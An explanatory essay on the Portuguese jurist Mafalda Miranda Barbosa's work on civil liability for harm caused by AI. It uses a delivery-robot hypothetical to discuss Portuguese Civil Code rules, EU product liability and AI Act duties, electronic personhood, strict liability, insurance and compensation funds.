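# Mafalda Miranda Barbosa on the Future of Civil Liability Challenged by Artificial Intelligence

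## The article and the legal ideas it relies on

Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm. Here the term covers only harm outside a contract, such as when a driver hits a cyclist or a builder drops a brick on a passer-by. Under the classic rules, a court looks for a person who did something wrong. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this harder because a machine that learns and acts on its own can injure somebody even when no one made a mistake that a court could identify.

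Mafalda Miranda Barbosa, an associate professor of law at the University of Coimbra in Portugal, has written several articles and a book on civil liability for AI. She came to the subject from the theory of causation. In a 2012 study she proposed replacing the usual cause-and-effect tests with imputation, a legal judgment that a harm belongs to a person's sphere of risk, and she has since applied the idea to AI.

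In 2020 Mafalda Miranda Barbosa published *O futuro da responsabilidade civil desafiada pela inteligência artificial* ("The future of civil liability challenged by artificial intelligence") in the second volume of *Revista de Direito da Responsabilidade*, a Portuguese journal of liability law (pages 280 to 326). She asks who should pay when an AI system causes harm, and what the law should do where its existing rules give no answer. Following the order in its subtitle, the article first discusses the difficulties of the traditional models and then ways to a solution.

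The Porto jurist Torres (2024) gives more detail through page references to the article in *Análise da Resolução do Parlamento Europeu, de 20 de Outubro de 2020*. On pages 286 to 293, Barbosa considers how several liability rules of the Portuguese Civil Code apply to harm from AI. On pages 296 to 315, she rejects electronic personhood, the proposal to give an AI system legal personality so that it could owe compensation. On page 321, she argues that liability for software should extend to the security and program updates a system needs over its life. Torres takes from her pages on the Civil Code the conclusion that Portuguese law may be unable to deal with most cases of harm from AI.

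Barbosa states her alternative most plainly in a 2023 sequel, whose title begins *Ainda o futuro* ("Still the future"). According to Torres, she called there for a rule of strict liability (liability without fault) and wanted national legislators to adopt one if the European Union (EU) did not. Her book *Inteligência artificial*, published in 2021 with a second edition in 2024, treats the subject in a similar order. Its liability chapter begins with the shortcomings of the traditional models, then discusses remedies: liability of the machines themselves, compensation funds, and special rules of strict liability. It ends with the EU's responses.

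### The article and the 2020 resolution

Also in 2020, the European Parliament proposed an EU regulation on civil liability for AI in its *Resolução do Parlamento Europeu, de 20 de outubro de 2020* (procedure number 2020/2014(INL)). The dates suggest that the article is not a commentary on this resolution.

Henrique Sousa Antunes, a law professor at the Universidade Católica Portuguesa in Lisbon, finished his own critique of the resolution on 22 November 2020, about a month after the vote. In that critique, *A responsabilidade civil aplicável à inteligência artificial*, Antunes (2021) already cites Barbosa's article by volume and page. He cites it for its long discussion of the report on AI liability that a European Commission expert group produced at the end of 2019. According to Antunes, that report had already suggested the Parliament's basic model (strict liability for high-risk systems,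 presumed fault for the rest), so Barbosa could discuss much of the resolution's substance before the resolution existed.

This circumstantial evidence makes it unlikely that the article deals with the resolution as adopted, but leaves open whether she discussed an earlier draft. She assesses the adopted text in later work. Torres cites her 2021 article in the same journal for her reading of the resolution. *IA, riscos e responsabilidade* (Barbosa, 2024) gives a fuller assessment, with praise and reservations. It appeared in the *Revista Brasileira de Direito Civil* and grew out of a conference invitation from the University of São Paulo.

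Between 2021 and 2023 she published four further articles on the subject in *Revista de Direito da Responsabilidade*. Going by the use Torres makes of them, they divide the ground roughly like this:

- *Inteligência artificial, responsabilidade civil e causalidade* (2021) applies her theory of imputation to the resolution.
- *Sistemas autónomos e responsabilidade* (2022) returns at length to electronic personhood, and criticises a presumption of causation in the directive on AI liability that the Commission proposed in September 2022.
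- *Ainda o futuro da responsabilidade civil pelos danos causados por sistemas de IA* (2023) connects liability with the duties in the EU's AI Act, besides the call for strict liability.
- *Da periferia para o centro* (2023) takes up whether liability for AI might change the general doctrine of civil liability, and presses the attack on the Commission's presumption.

Barbosa has also written about automated investment advice, in *Robots advisors e responsabilidade civil* (2020), and about profiling and discriminatory automated decisions (2021).

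### A delivery robot and two pedestrians

Suppose a company delivers parcels with an autonomous robot. It bought the robot from a developer, which wrote the original program and sends out updates. The robot also collects data on its rounds and adjusts its behaviour in response. Shortly after an update, it swerves on the pavement and injures two pedestrians. Engineers examine the robot but cannot tell whether the original program, the update or the collected data made it swerve. Neither pedestrian has a contract with the company or the developer.

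In Portugal the pedestrians would start from article 483 of the Civil Code. Anyone who unlawfully, and either intentionally or negligently, violates another person's right or a legal provision meant to protect other people's interests must compensate the injured person for the resulting damage. Pereira (2023) divides this rule into five requirements in *Responsabilidade Civil Delitual e Inteligência Artificial*, a Coimbra master's thesis that Barbosa supervised: a voluntary act, unlawfulness, damage, a causal link and fault. The claimant normally has to prove all of them.

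The act must be a person's. A robot's swerve does not qualify, so the pedestrians have to identify something the company or the developer did or failed to do, such as releasing the update or sending the robot out that morning.

Unlawfulness is easy to establish in their case, since bodily injury violates a right that holds against everybody. It would be harder to establish for a café on the same street that lost a morning's trade because the police closed the pavement. The café has lost money, but none of its rights has been violated, and Portuguese law generally does not compensate such purely economic loss.

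Damage has to be real. Pereira points out that a mere attempt or a narrowly averted harm gives no claim, so a third pedestrian who jumped clear unhurt would get nothing. Compensation aims to restore the situation that would have existed without the harmful event, and someone who suffered no damage is already in that situation.

The two injured pedestrians would struggle to prove causation. They must connect their injuries to the particular act they complain of, but the engineers have told them that three explanations are possible. A claim against the developer over the update fails if the data caused the accident, and a claim against the company over how it let the robot gather data fails if the program was flawed from the beginning.

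Fault means that the defendant acted intentionally or negligently. Even if the pedestrians proved that the update caused the swerve, the developer could argue that it had tested the update as carefully as anyone could expect.

Pereira observes that a party to a contract has one advantage, because the contract identifies who had to perform. An injured person who has no contract must first find out whom to sue.

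### Liability with and without fault

Everything described so far is fault-based liability. Under strict liability, a defendant who runs or benefits from a source of risk must pay for the damage it causes, even if the defendant was careful. Claimants must still show damage and connect it to that risk.

European law has long used strict liability where machines and mass production make accidents a predictable by-product of useful activity. Antunes gives the two standard examples. The keeper of a car is liable for the vehicle's risks, whatever its age and wherever it is driven. Under a 1985 European directive, the producer of a defective product is also liable without fault, which the preamble justifies as a fair way to divide the risks of modern technical production.

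Portuguese courts cannot add to these cases, because the second paragraph of article 483 allows liability without fault only where the law specifically provides for it. Even a judge who thinks a delivery robot is as dangerous as a car cannot make the company pay without fault unless a statute allows it. Fault is the rule, and the legislature decides which risks people must answer for even when they have been careful. This is why so much of the Portuguese discussion ends in an appeal to lawmakers. Pereira reasons that, because a machine cannot itself be at fault, either the claimant must prove fault in the producer or supplier, or the legislature must create a new case of strict liability.

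A presumption of fault lies between the two regimes, treating the defendant as at fault unless the defendant proves otherwise. The pedestrians would no longer have to prove what happened in the developer's testing department. Instead, the developer would have to show that its testing was good enough, and one with thorough records might still avoid liability.

In the 2024 article, Barbosa ranks fault-based liability above strict liability because it more fully serves what she sees as the purpose of law, and she warns that a regime without fault cannot secure all the purposes of civil liability. For her, the choice between the two depends on more than who is better able to pay. She still thinks strict liability is justified in certain fields because of the nature of the activity, and she counts AI among them.

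One of the purposes at stake is prevention. People who know that they will have to pay for carelessness tend to take more care, and Pereira considers this especially important for programmers, who release systems whose later behaviour they cannot fully foresee. But prevention may not require fault. Antunes argues that liability without fault also prevents harm, since it pushes those who face it to take extra care. He seems right at least about companies that can reduce accidents by spending more on testing, since they have a reason to do so under either regime. Barbosa's point still holds in a narrower form, because a strict rule makes careful and careless developers pay alike, so a judgment against either does not imply blame.

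### The features of AI that cause the trouble

There is little dispute about what makes these rules hard to apply to AI. The preamble to the Parliament's proposed regulation, which Antunes quotes, lists much the same features as Barbosa does. Her most compact version is in the 2024 article, where she goes through four features and considers how each affects a claim.

Barbosa first discusses connectivity. AI systems work in networks, so connections can fail and outsiders can break in. Barbosa takes two examples from a Commission report of February 2020. Iceland had notified the EU's product-safety system of a children's smartwatch whose location function could let strangers reach the child wearing it. Germany had reported a passenger car whose radio software had security gaps that might let a third party into the vehicle's control systems. If an intruder had used a similar gap to steer the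 delivery robot into the pedestrians, the intruder's act and the developer's weak security would together have caused the harm, and a court would have to decide how much of it to attribute to the developer.

Autonomy is another difficulty, because a system that learns can change considerably during its useful life and make decisions that its initial programming did not lay down. If it goes wrong on its own, its user has not, on the face of it, been negligent. The company that sent out its robot, for example, did the same thing it did every other morning. Barbosa adds the philosophical point that such a machine processes billions of pieces of data faster than any human can but has no access to the meaning of the signs it handles, which makes it prone to distortions. Her legal argument does not depend on this, since a machine that did grasp meanings could be just as hard to predict and would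 leave its user in the same position.

Because the system depends on data, part of its safety is outside anyone's full control. Inaccurate data distort the results, and neither the programmer nor the user can check everything that comes in. The corrupt data may come from another AI system. Users can also alter a product, several businesses may cooperate in running it, and people download new applications onto it after the sale. Barbosa therefore calls the system an ecosystem, in which one usually cannot identify the true cause of the damage. The robot's swerve already has three competing explanations, and a real investigation might have to add the mapping service, the mobile network and any other machines that had supplied the robot with information.

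The last feature is opacity. Drawing on Jenna Burrell, Frank Pasquale and other writers on algorithms, Barbosa divides it into three forms. Corporate opacity arises when companies deliberately keep their algorithms closed to protect trade secrets. Cognitive opacity arises because the public cannot understand how an algorithm works or read the programming language it uses. Technical opacity arises with deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, because even the programmers cannot trace how the software reached a decision.

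The three forms call for different remedies. A court could overcome corporate opacity by ordering the developer to hand over its files, and an expert witness could explain the files to the pedestrians and the judge. Technical opacity would remain, because the developer could disclose every record it has and still be unable to say why the robot swerved.

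## Why existing liability rules struggle with harm caused by AI

Fault-based liability under article 483 still covers many accidents involving AI. In her January 2020 article on robo-advisers (programs that give investment advice), Barbosa lists ways a person can be at fault: someone may skip an update, a programmer may make a mistake or fail to find one, or lax security may let a hacker in. If the delivery company had ignored an update for a month and the robot had hit the two pedestrians because of a bug the update would have fixed, the pedestrians would have an ordinary negligence claim.

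Barbosa considers fault-based liability insufficient where everyone took proper care. Portuguese law has several other rules under which the claimant has to prove less, but none covers all harm caused by AI.

### Other rules in the Civil Code

Article 493 contains two presumptions of fault. Under its first paragraph, people who have a thing in their power and a duty to watch over it are liable for the damage it causes, unless they prove that they were not at fault or that the damage would have happened anyway. The second paragraph covers activities that are dangerous in themselves or because of the means used, and defendants must prove that they took every precaution the circumstances required. The delivery company has the robot in its power, so the pedestrians could rely on the first paragraph. They could also invoke the second by arguing that using a self-steering machine makes delivery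 on a crowded pavement dangerous.

Either way, the company can defend itself by pointing to its maintenance records, its staff training and its choice of a quiet route. Barbosa thinks this defence can succeed when the harm comes from the robot's normal autonomous operation.

Article 500 makes a principal liable, without fault, for harm done by someone acting on the principal's behalf. For example, an employer must compensate a person knocked over by its careless courier. But the rule applies only if the courier would also be liable, and a robot cannot be. Barbosa therefore considers the rule unusable for robots unless the law treats them as persons, which she opposes. Oddly, this means that a company that replaces its couriers with robots escapes a form of strict liability it used to bear.

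Under Article 503, whoever has effective control of a land vehicle and uses it in their own interest is liable for its characteristic risks, without fault and even when the vehicle is stationary. The company decides when the robot goes out and profits from its rounds, so the main dispute would be whether a parcel robot on a pavement is a land vehicle. If it is, the pedestrians could recover compensation up to the Code's caps, whichever of the three explanations for the swerve is true. The rule would not help a patient harmed by a diagnostic program, and a judge could not extend it to that case.

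### Purely financial loss

The café that lost a morning's trade has a different problem, because the accident violated none of its rights. In the robo-adviser article, Barbosa discusses at length why the law should treat such losses differently. One common answer is that economic interests matter less than people or property. She agrees that they matter less than people, but not that they matter less than property, since much wealth no longer consists of land or goods.

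Barbosa takes the fear of unlimited liability more seriously. Economic interests are so connected that one loss leads to many others, and a small mistake could result in ruinous damages. Her own justification for limiting liability is one of principle. Responsibility for other people must end somewhere, and in a competitive market people may lawfully damage each other's economic interests. Courts may still look for a proper legal basis to compensate a financial loss where refusing would be shocking, but they may not bypass the legal system to do so.

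Portuguese law already lets a victim of purely financial loss claim for abuse of a right or for breach of a provision meant to protect other people's interests. The second basis helps an investor who loses money on a robo-adviser's unsuitable recommendation. Barbosa classifies the relevant duties in the Portuguese Securities Code as protective provisions, and article 304-A of that code presumes fault when the loss comes from a breach of the duty to inform. The investor will usually have a contract as well. Victims of purely financial loss therefore have a fairly good chance of compensation in a regulated sector but a poor one elsewhere.

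The investor may lose even with the benefit of a presumption of fault. Barbosa describes a robo-adviser that has an error-free algorithm and complete information about the client, but still gives bad advice because of what it has learned. The firm could then rebut the presumption, much as the careful delivery company could.

### Defective products

Portugal implemented the 1985 product liability directive through Decree-Law 383/89. Under this law, the pedestrians would have to show that the robot was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people can legitimately expect, but they would not have to show that the developer was careless.

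A product liability claim first requires a product, which the decree defines as a movable thing, even one built into something else. Barbosa agrees with the Portuguese jurist João Calvão da Silva that software qualifies, though she notes that products and services are hard to tell apart in digital settings. She also points out that a robot with legal personality would no longer be a thing. Electronic personhood would therefore prevent the people it was supposed to help from bringing this claim.

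Defects are harder to identify when a robot learns from experience. A robot is defective if it has no emergency stop, lacks necessary sensors, is poorly protected against intruders or is sold without proper warnings. But a robot that learns dangerous behavior while in use may still match its design exactly. Barbosa regards autonomous action as an intrinsic characteristic of such a machine, not a sign of a defect. This view may be too favorable to the developer. The legal test is the safety people can expect, and they can expect a parcel robot not to run into them, regardless of how it came to do so.

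The developer has two further defences that depend on timing. It escapes liability if the defect did not exist when it put the robot into circulation. Under the development-risk defence, it also escapes liability if the science and technology at that time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Both defences suit a robot that learns, since it may become dangerous only after it is sold. Barbosa quotes Manuel Felício, who asks whether producers of driverless cars should be liable for failures that will inevitably happen occasionally, whatever the state of the art.

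The 1985 rules also cover only death, personal injury and damage to property other than the defective product that is meant for private use, so the pedestrians qualify but the investor does not.

Under the old rules, the robot's developer could argue that the machine was fine when it was sold last year. Torres reports that Barbosa proposes extending software liability to later updates. A developer that keeps sending updates keeps shaping the product, so the date of sale is an arbitrary point at which to end its responsibility.

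Directive (EU) 2024/2853 adopts much of this. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for Portugal and the other member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

| Problem under the 1985 rules | Position under the 2024 directive |
|---|---|
| Doubt about whether software is a product | Software is a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity |
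| Harm from learning after sale | Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they assess whether it is defective |
| Defects that arise after sale | The manufacturer cannot rely on the date of sale if the defect comes from an update, or a missing safety update, within its control |
| Development-risk defence | The defence survives, but takes account of what was discoverable while the manufacturer still controlled the product |
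| Proof of defect and causation | Courts can order disclosure, and must presume a defect or a causal link if complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely |
| Purely financial loss | Still outside the regime |

This would help the pedestrians considerably. The developer supplied both the original program and the update, and the robot's capacity to learn now counts in assessing the product, so the pedestrians might not have to choose among the three explanations. The delivery company, however, uses the robot but did not manufacture it. Someone hurt by the way a company used a sound product would still depend on the Civil Code.

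### AI Act duties as standards of care

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates safety and does not itself provide compensation for injured people. But it imposes detailed duties, which Barbosa wants civil courts to use. Suppliers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must manage risks throughout development, use data that are as complete and free of errors as possible, and design the systems to log events and allow human supervision. Businesses that use such a system must follow its instructions, assign competent staff to supervise it, monitor it, and keep the logs they control.

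In her 2024 article, Barbosa suggests that some of these duties come from provisions meant to protect other people's interests. If so, breaching such a duty would be unlawful under article 483, and a court could presume fault from the breach, as Portuguese doctrine already accepts in general. She also considers whether they are *deveres no tráfego*, duties on whoever creates or controls a source of danger to take reasonable steps against it. Torres notes that German courts developed this idea early in the twentieth century. Duties owed only to public authorities would not count.

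Suppose the robot is high-risk under the AI Act and the company assigned nobody to supervise it. The pedestrians could point to the missing supervisor without having to work out what a reasonable delivery company does. A café owner might gain even more, because a protective provision can allow compensation for purely financial loss. But the owner would have to show that the duty is meant to prevent that kind of loss, which is doubtful for a rule about physical safety.

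Barbosa finds it unclear how far a claimant could rebut the Act's presumption that certain systems conform to its requirements. She also objects that the Act assumes people can control the risk, when in practice much autonomous behaviour escapes control. If a company has performed every duty and the robot still swerves, the pedestrians have no breach of the Act to rely on.

The duties also apply in stages. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the bans on certain practices began in February 2025, most duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products already under EU safety law were due a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. A claimant must therefore check that the duty applied to the defendant on the day of the accident.

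### From cause and effect to spheres of risk

Under the but-for test, the defendant's act was a cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. For the robot, the court would have to determine what would have happened that morning without the update, and the engineers cannot tell it. Pereira adds that too many people meet the test, because the robot would not have been on that pavement without the contribution of each person who helped make and sell it.

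Portuguese courts mostly read a narrower test, adequate causation, into article 563 of the Civil Code. They ask whether an act of that kind would, in normal circumstances, tend to produce such harm. Pereira cites Supreme Court judgments of 2013 and 2017 that apply it. Following Barbosa, he objects that the answer depends on whose foresight the court adopts, and that an unpredictable machine has no normal behaviour to use as a benchmark. The last point seems overstated, because anyone can see that heavy machines on pavements tend to injure pedestrians, even if nobody can predict a particular swerve.

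Barbosa's alternative begins by separating two questions that the traditional approach merges. The first is whether the defendant's conduct is linked to the violation of a right, here the bodily injury. The second is whether the injury is linked to losses such as hospital bills and missed wages. Barbosa uses imputation to answer the first question, and it works differently under the two kinds of liability.

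Under fault-based liability, a person who breaches a duty of care and so increases a risk acquires a sphere of risk. For Barbosa, this sphere includes every injury that compliance could have avoided. Under strict liability, the legislature defines the sphere in advance, and it includes the injuries in which the risk that prompted the law has materialised. She insists that the court is making a legal judgment about the purpose of the duty or the law, not estimating a probability.

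The court then compares this sphere with others. Some harms belong to the ordinary risks of life. In an example of Barbosa's that Pereira retells, one man insults another, who moves to a different city because of the insult and dies there in an earthquake. The insult is a but-for cause of the death, but everybody runs the risk of earthquakes. Other harms belong partly or wholly to the victim's sphere, as when a pedestrian who knows the danger freely jumps in front of the robot for a video. A third party may also have a sphere, but a defendant who had a duty to keep that third party out remains responsible.

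The duty to supervise exists partly to stop robots from hitting people. Because the company had no supervisor and its robot hit two pedestrians, the pedestrians need not prove that a supervisor would have reached the stop button in time.

This makes claimants' case much easier, but it does not remove the need for factual causation. Barbosa acknowledges that claimants under a strict rule may still struggle to show that the algorithm played any part in their injury. Its part is obvious when a robot injures someone on a pavement, but could be the whole dispute when the case concerns a medical diagnosis. Her own test also relies on a counterfactual, since a court must imagine that the defendant complied in order to decide what harm compliance could have avoided. She lowers the threshold by requiring only that compliance might have avoided the harm, not that it would have.

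### When several possible causes cannot be separated

Suppose two hunters fire at the same moment with guns of the same calibre, and one bullet kills a man. If nobody can tell who fired it, neither hunter is liable under the but-for test, because the man's family cannot prove that either one caused his death.

The German Civil Code makes both liable. The Portuguese code has no express rule, and Pereira describes a long disagreement about how to interpret its silence. António Menezes Cordeiro reads it as a rejection of liability. Adriano Vaz Serra, who prepared much of the 1966 code's law of obligations, had proposed presuming causation where people take part in a dangerous activity together. His proposal did not become law, which gives Menezes Cordeiro's reading some support. Calvão da Silva thinks the legislature left the question unresolved, so courts should settle it by the ordinary methods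 of interpretation.

Barbosa relies on article 497, under which several people who are responsible for the same damage are jointly liable. An opponent can reply that this assumes the point in dispute, since nobody has shown that both hunters are responsible. Under her theory of imputation, each hunter is responsible because each created a sphere of risk that covers the death, regardless of whose bullet it was. Readers who reject that theory have little reason to accept her use of article 497.

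In her 2024 article, Barbosa applies this to a case almost identical to the robot's, in which an injury may come from the initial programming, later updates or data the system collected. Everyone whose sphere covers the injury is jointly liable. Each pedestrian could claim the full amount from either the developer or the company, and whichever paid could seek a contribution from the other. A defendant avoids liability by proving either that the injury did not result from its risk or that it did not result from any breach of duty on its part. Showing that another cause was equally likely is not enough. If a separate firm had supplied the update, for example, that firm could show that the robot never installed it.

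Barbosa criticises a 2023 Brazilian bill that would hold suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable without fault, but only to the extent of their participation in the damage. Her objection is that it may be impossible to determine how much each of them participated.

As long as liability depends on fault, a defendant acquires a sphere of risk only by breaching a duty. Barbosa's rule therefore helps a claimant who faces several careless defendants and cannot show whose carelessness caused the damage. It does not help if the developer tested properly and the company supervised properly. Pereira seems to go further, treating everyone who takes part in making and running a robot as having assumed a sphere of risk. That comes close to strict liability, which Portuguese courts cannot introduce on their own.

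Joint liability changes who pays for the engineers' ignorance but does not reduce it. Barbosa acknowledges that her solution puts the burden of technological opacity on whoever controls the system. She also expects it to reduce corporate opacity, presumably because a company that needs its records to escape liability has a reason to keep and disclose them. Pereira adds that firms will take more care before releasing a system if they may have to pay for harm they did not cause.

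These are decent reasons for the choice, though they are weaker when the technology is opaque. A developer that cannot explain the swerve may be unable to prove that its program didn't cause it, so it could escape liability mainly in theory. Pereira accepts that somebody who had nothing to do with the harm may end up paying. American law offers a compromise in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a case about the drug DES, where each manufacturer's share of liability followed its share of the market. That would be fairer to a small supplier, but AI components are rarely as interchangeable as generic drugs. Leaving the loss with the pedestrians is also a choice, and it makes them bear the uncertainty even though they had no say in how anyone built or used the robot.

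### The case that existing rules are enough

In her master's thesis at the Universidade Católica in Lisbon, *Inteligência Artificial e Responsabilidade Civil*, Simões (2020) argues that Portuguese law can already determine who should pay. She treats an AI system as a thing and argues that whoever controls it and benefits from it should also bear its risks, through the duty of supervision in article 493. Product liability would cover defects, incorrect data and missing updates.

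Her best argument is that the law can hold people responsible for what they use without knowing how it works inside. The Civil Code already does this for animals, which also learn and act on their own. But the comparison also helps Barbosa, because the Code has no equivalent for AI of the strict liability in article 502. Besides the presumption of fault in article 493, that article makes people who use animals in their own interest strictly liable for damage that results from the special danger of using them.

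Simões also warns that a pessimistic legal approach could hold back useful technology, and points out that the law leaves some harm caused by humans uncompensated too. She is right that a gap in compensation is not necessarily a defect in the law. But she relies on a presumption that a careful user can rebut. A 2015 Lisbon appeal judgment she quotes also requires the claimant to prove an unlawful act before the presumption applies. She herself calls causation the great difficulty, asking how a court can attribute harm to a human who does not control the system.

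Her case also rests on AI systems needing human handling, as she thought they still did in 2020. A duty of supervision achieves less as systems need less handling, because a supervisor who could not have foreseen or stopped what the system did has not neglected that duty. The 2024 directive partly makes up for this by strengthening claims against manufacturers. But a person injured by a system that had no defect and was used carefully would still have no claim unless a rule such as article 503 applied.

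## Strict liability, compulsory insurance and compensation funds as solutions

If nobody was careless and the product had no defect, an injured person needs someone else to claim against. One proposal, electronic personhood, is to make the AI system itself liable. Barbosa devotes 20 of her article's 47 pages to this idea, and Torres counts her among the many Portuguese scholars who reject it. She gives her reasons in *Inteligência Artificial, E-Persons e Direito* ("Artificial intelligence, e-persons and law"), an essay from the same year that began as a conference paper in Coimbra.

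### Making the system itself liable

In a resolution on robotics of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating a special legal status for robots in the long term. At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would be electronic persons, responsible for making good any damage they cause. The Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots become, the less anyone can regard them as simple tools of a manufacturer, owner or user.

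Supporters also compare robots with existing legal persons. They argue that some robots are more intelligent than a small child or a patient in a coma, and that a company is a legal person without being human. In her book, Barbosa traces the case for electronic personhood partly to a view of the human being as essentially a rational individual. She follows this view from Descartes to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. Her essay cites the legal scholar Horst Eidenmüller, who describes smart robots as able to choose between courses of action and understand the consequences. On that view, a court might hold a driverless car liable instead of its user, but Eidenmüller points out that the car would then need to be able to own property or make contracts.

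Barbosa argues that the comparison with the coma patient fails because intelligence is not what makes the patient a person. The law recognises human beings as persons because of their dignity, which they keep even when they cannot act. A robot's autonomy is only technological, because the robot selects among options by running its program, without the concern for others that ethical action requires. She adds that robots will always lack a soul, but her argument does not need this claim, since a reader who does not believe in souls can still agree that the patient's legal status never depended on a test of reasoning.

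Companies are a harder case, because the law gives them legal personality for practical reasons. Barbosa reviews the classic theories, from Savigny's view of the legal person as a fiction to Gierke's view of it as a real organism. She concludes that the law creates legal persons to serve the human interests behind them. An association, for example, lets its members pursue goals they could not pursue as well alone. She finds no human interest that a robot's personality would serve, unless the purpose is to let people escape responsibility.

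A robot also has no money. If the two pedestrians won a case against the delivery robot, they could at most seize the robot itself. A judgment against a robot is worth little unless a human being or a company pays, so Barbosa concludes that liability must end up with a person behind the machine anyway.

A legislature could require whoever puts a robot into service to provide it with capital. In *Sociedade de Informação, Responsabilidade Civil e Seguros*, Filipe Albuquerque Matos (2021) considers a related proposal to treat robots as separate pools of assets, and rejects both this and full personhood. Giving the robot capital would spare victims the search for the right defendant, but the money would still come from the manufacturer or the user. The law could achieve the same result without creating a new kind of person by making one of them liable and requiring insurance. If only the robot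 were liable, the pedestrians could recover no more than its capital, however much the delivery company had earned from the robot's rounds.

Henrique Sousa Antunes takes the opposite view and, according to Torres, criticises the 2020 resolution for abandoning electronic personhood and for giving compensation funds only a limited, supplementary role. The two criticisms are connected, because a robot backed by a well-financed fund could pay compensation. Torres consulted more than a dozen authors and found none who agreed with Antunes about personhood. Barbosa finds it incongruous that the 2017 resolution proposed studying electronic personhood while also calling for funds financed by the creators and owners of robots. If they must supply the money, it is hard to see what giving the robot legal personality adds.

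### Liability for a risk nobody could control

In her 2024 article, Barbosa prefers to make people liable without fault, for two reasons. First, AI systems are prone to cause harm, sometimes on a large scale and to fundamental interests. Second, when a system's autonomous behaviour causes harm, it is practically impossible to hold the programmer or user liable on the basis of fault.

The second ground is stronger. Many AI systems are harmless, and a delivery van with a tired driver may well be more dangerous than a small robot on the pavement. But the van's driver can be at fault for an accident, whereas a person injured by the robot may find that nobody was.

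Detailed duties of care do not fully solve this. Barbosa's example is an injury caused by data that the algorithm itself corrupted. Suppose the delivery robot mistakes a wet pavement for an empty lane, stores the mistake in its map and speeds up there the next day. The developer supplied clean data and the company supervised the robot as the rules required, so neither breached a duty. A legislature could add a duty to check the map every night, and someone would then be at fault for some of these accidents. But such a duty covers only failures that its drafters thought of, and Barbosa expects uncontrollable behaviour to become more common as the technology develops.

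Barbosa would place the risk on both those who program the system and those who use it. Under a strict rule, doing either can be enough for a person to acquire a sphere of risk, even if they breached no duty. She also writes in her essay on electronic persons that those who benefit from robots should be responsible. The pedestrians could therefore claim against the developer and the delivery company, whichever of the three explanations for the swerve was true.

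Every AI system carries the general risk that comes with autonomy and connectivity. Particular activities add their own risks, including very large losses, and Barbosa thinks this justifies treating some systems more strictly than others. For example, a robot that shares a pavement with children would need a stricter rule than a program that sorts holiday photos.

Strict liability still has limits. Barbosa distinguishes liability for a risk from liability for simply causing harm. If a thief picks up a parked robot and throws it through a shop window, the robot breaks the window, but no risk specific to AI materialises.

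Networked systems are more difficult because several businesses may depend on one another so closely that they form what Barbosa calls, in English, "technological units". She warns courts to be particularly careful when deciding whether such businesses share a sphere of risk. A firm whose live maps steer the robot could plausibly share that sphere, but the case is much weaker for the mobile network that carries the maps along with everyone's phone calls.

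### What strict liability gives up

One of Barbosa's two reservations is that strict liability usually comes with a ceiling on compensation, so it may not cover the whole loss. Suppose a statute capped each claim at €500,000, and one of the pedestrians needed care costing €800,000. That pedestrian would be €300,000 short, even though the rule is meant to help victims. The most badly injured people would tend to lose the most.

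Her other reservation is that strict liability gives up the moral judgment that a finding of fault expresses. She accepts both drawbacks for AI because of the nature of the activity. When autonomous behaviour that nobody could have prevented causes an accident, a court has no wrongdoing to condemn, and insisting on fault would leave the victim uncompensated.

A legislature can reduce both drawbacks by keeping fault-based claims alongside the strict rule. The Portuguese Civil Code does this for road accidents, where its ceilings apply only if the person liable was not at fault. The badly injured pedestrian could then take the €500,000 and sue the developer for the rest, if there was evidence of negligent testing. But a victim whose losses fall below the ceiling has little reason to spend years proving carelessness, so courts would probably find fault less often, even though the law still allowed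 them to.

### How insurance and funds would work

Strict liability is of little use against a defendant who cannot pay. Torres compares the 2020 resolution's scheme with the Portuguese law on accidents at work, which protects workers through strict liability, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Applied to AI, such a scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The law makes a person liable without fault and obliges that person to insure. This would usually be the operator, though Barbosa mentions that a producer could hold insurance for all the robots it makes.
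2. After an accident, the insurer compensates the victim up to the limit of the policy.
3. The insurer can then take over the victim's claim against anybody else liable for the same damage, up to the amount it has paid. If a defective update caused the accident, for instance, the company's insurer could recover from the developer.
4. The compensation fund pays victims whom liability and insurance have left uncompensated.

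In the example above, the insurer would pay €500,000, and the pedestrian might claim the remaining €300,000 from the fund. Businesses and insurers would still dispute among themselves whose technology failed, but by then the pedestrian would have received most of the money.

Matos argues that compulsory insurance also requires compulsory registration of robots. Someone knocked down on a pavement by an unmarked robot would have no way to find the insurer. Cars have number plates partly for this reason.

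Barbosa considers a fund worth exploring for cases in which nobody can identify which part of an AI system caused the damage. With a health app, for example, the failure may be in the patient's phone, in a sensor attached to the body or in the connection to the place where the data are stored. How often the fund would pay depends on the liability rule, however. If everyone whose sphere of risk covers the injury is jointly liable, as Barbosa proposes, the patient can recover damages without knowing which part failed. The fund would then mainly serve people whose losses exceed a ceiling, whose defendant is uninsured or who cannot find a defendant.

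Barbosa insists that a fund should pay only as a last resort. An early draft of the 2017 resolution suggested a fund for damage that no insurance covered or for which nobody was liable, but the adopted text gave funds a wider role. Barbosa objects that a fund that is not a last resort removes responsibility, and with it the law, from the solution. At that stage she doubted the merit of such funds. Torres reports that she later praised the 2020 resolution for making its funds a last resort.

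Her objection is convincing against a fund that replaces liability. If every AI business paid the same contribution and victims could claim only from the fund, a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one. The objection is weaker against a fund that pays victims first and then recovers the money from whoever is liable, as an insurer would. Victims would get their money sooner, and the liable business would still pay.

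### Objections to compulsory cover and ceilings

According to Torres, Matos recognised the usefulness of insurance in a 2020 essay but criticised making it compulsory. A year later, however, Matos described compulsory insurance for robots as a necessary solution. He did not object to strict liability itself, and Torres cites the same 2020 essay in support of a special regime of liability without fault.

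Torres also reports that Matos, writing before the Parliament adopted its resolution, opposed ceilings. Antunes supports them because they help create a working insurance market. Both positions are reasonable, because a ceiling leaves the worst-injured victims without full compensation, but without one an insurer cannot know the most it might have to pay for an accident.

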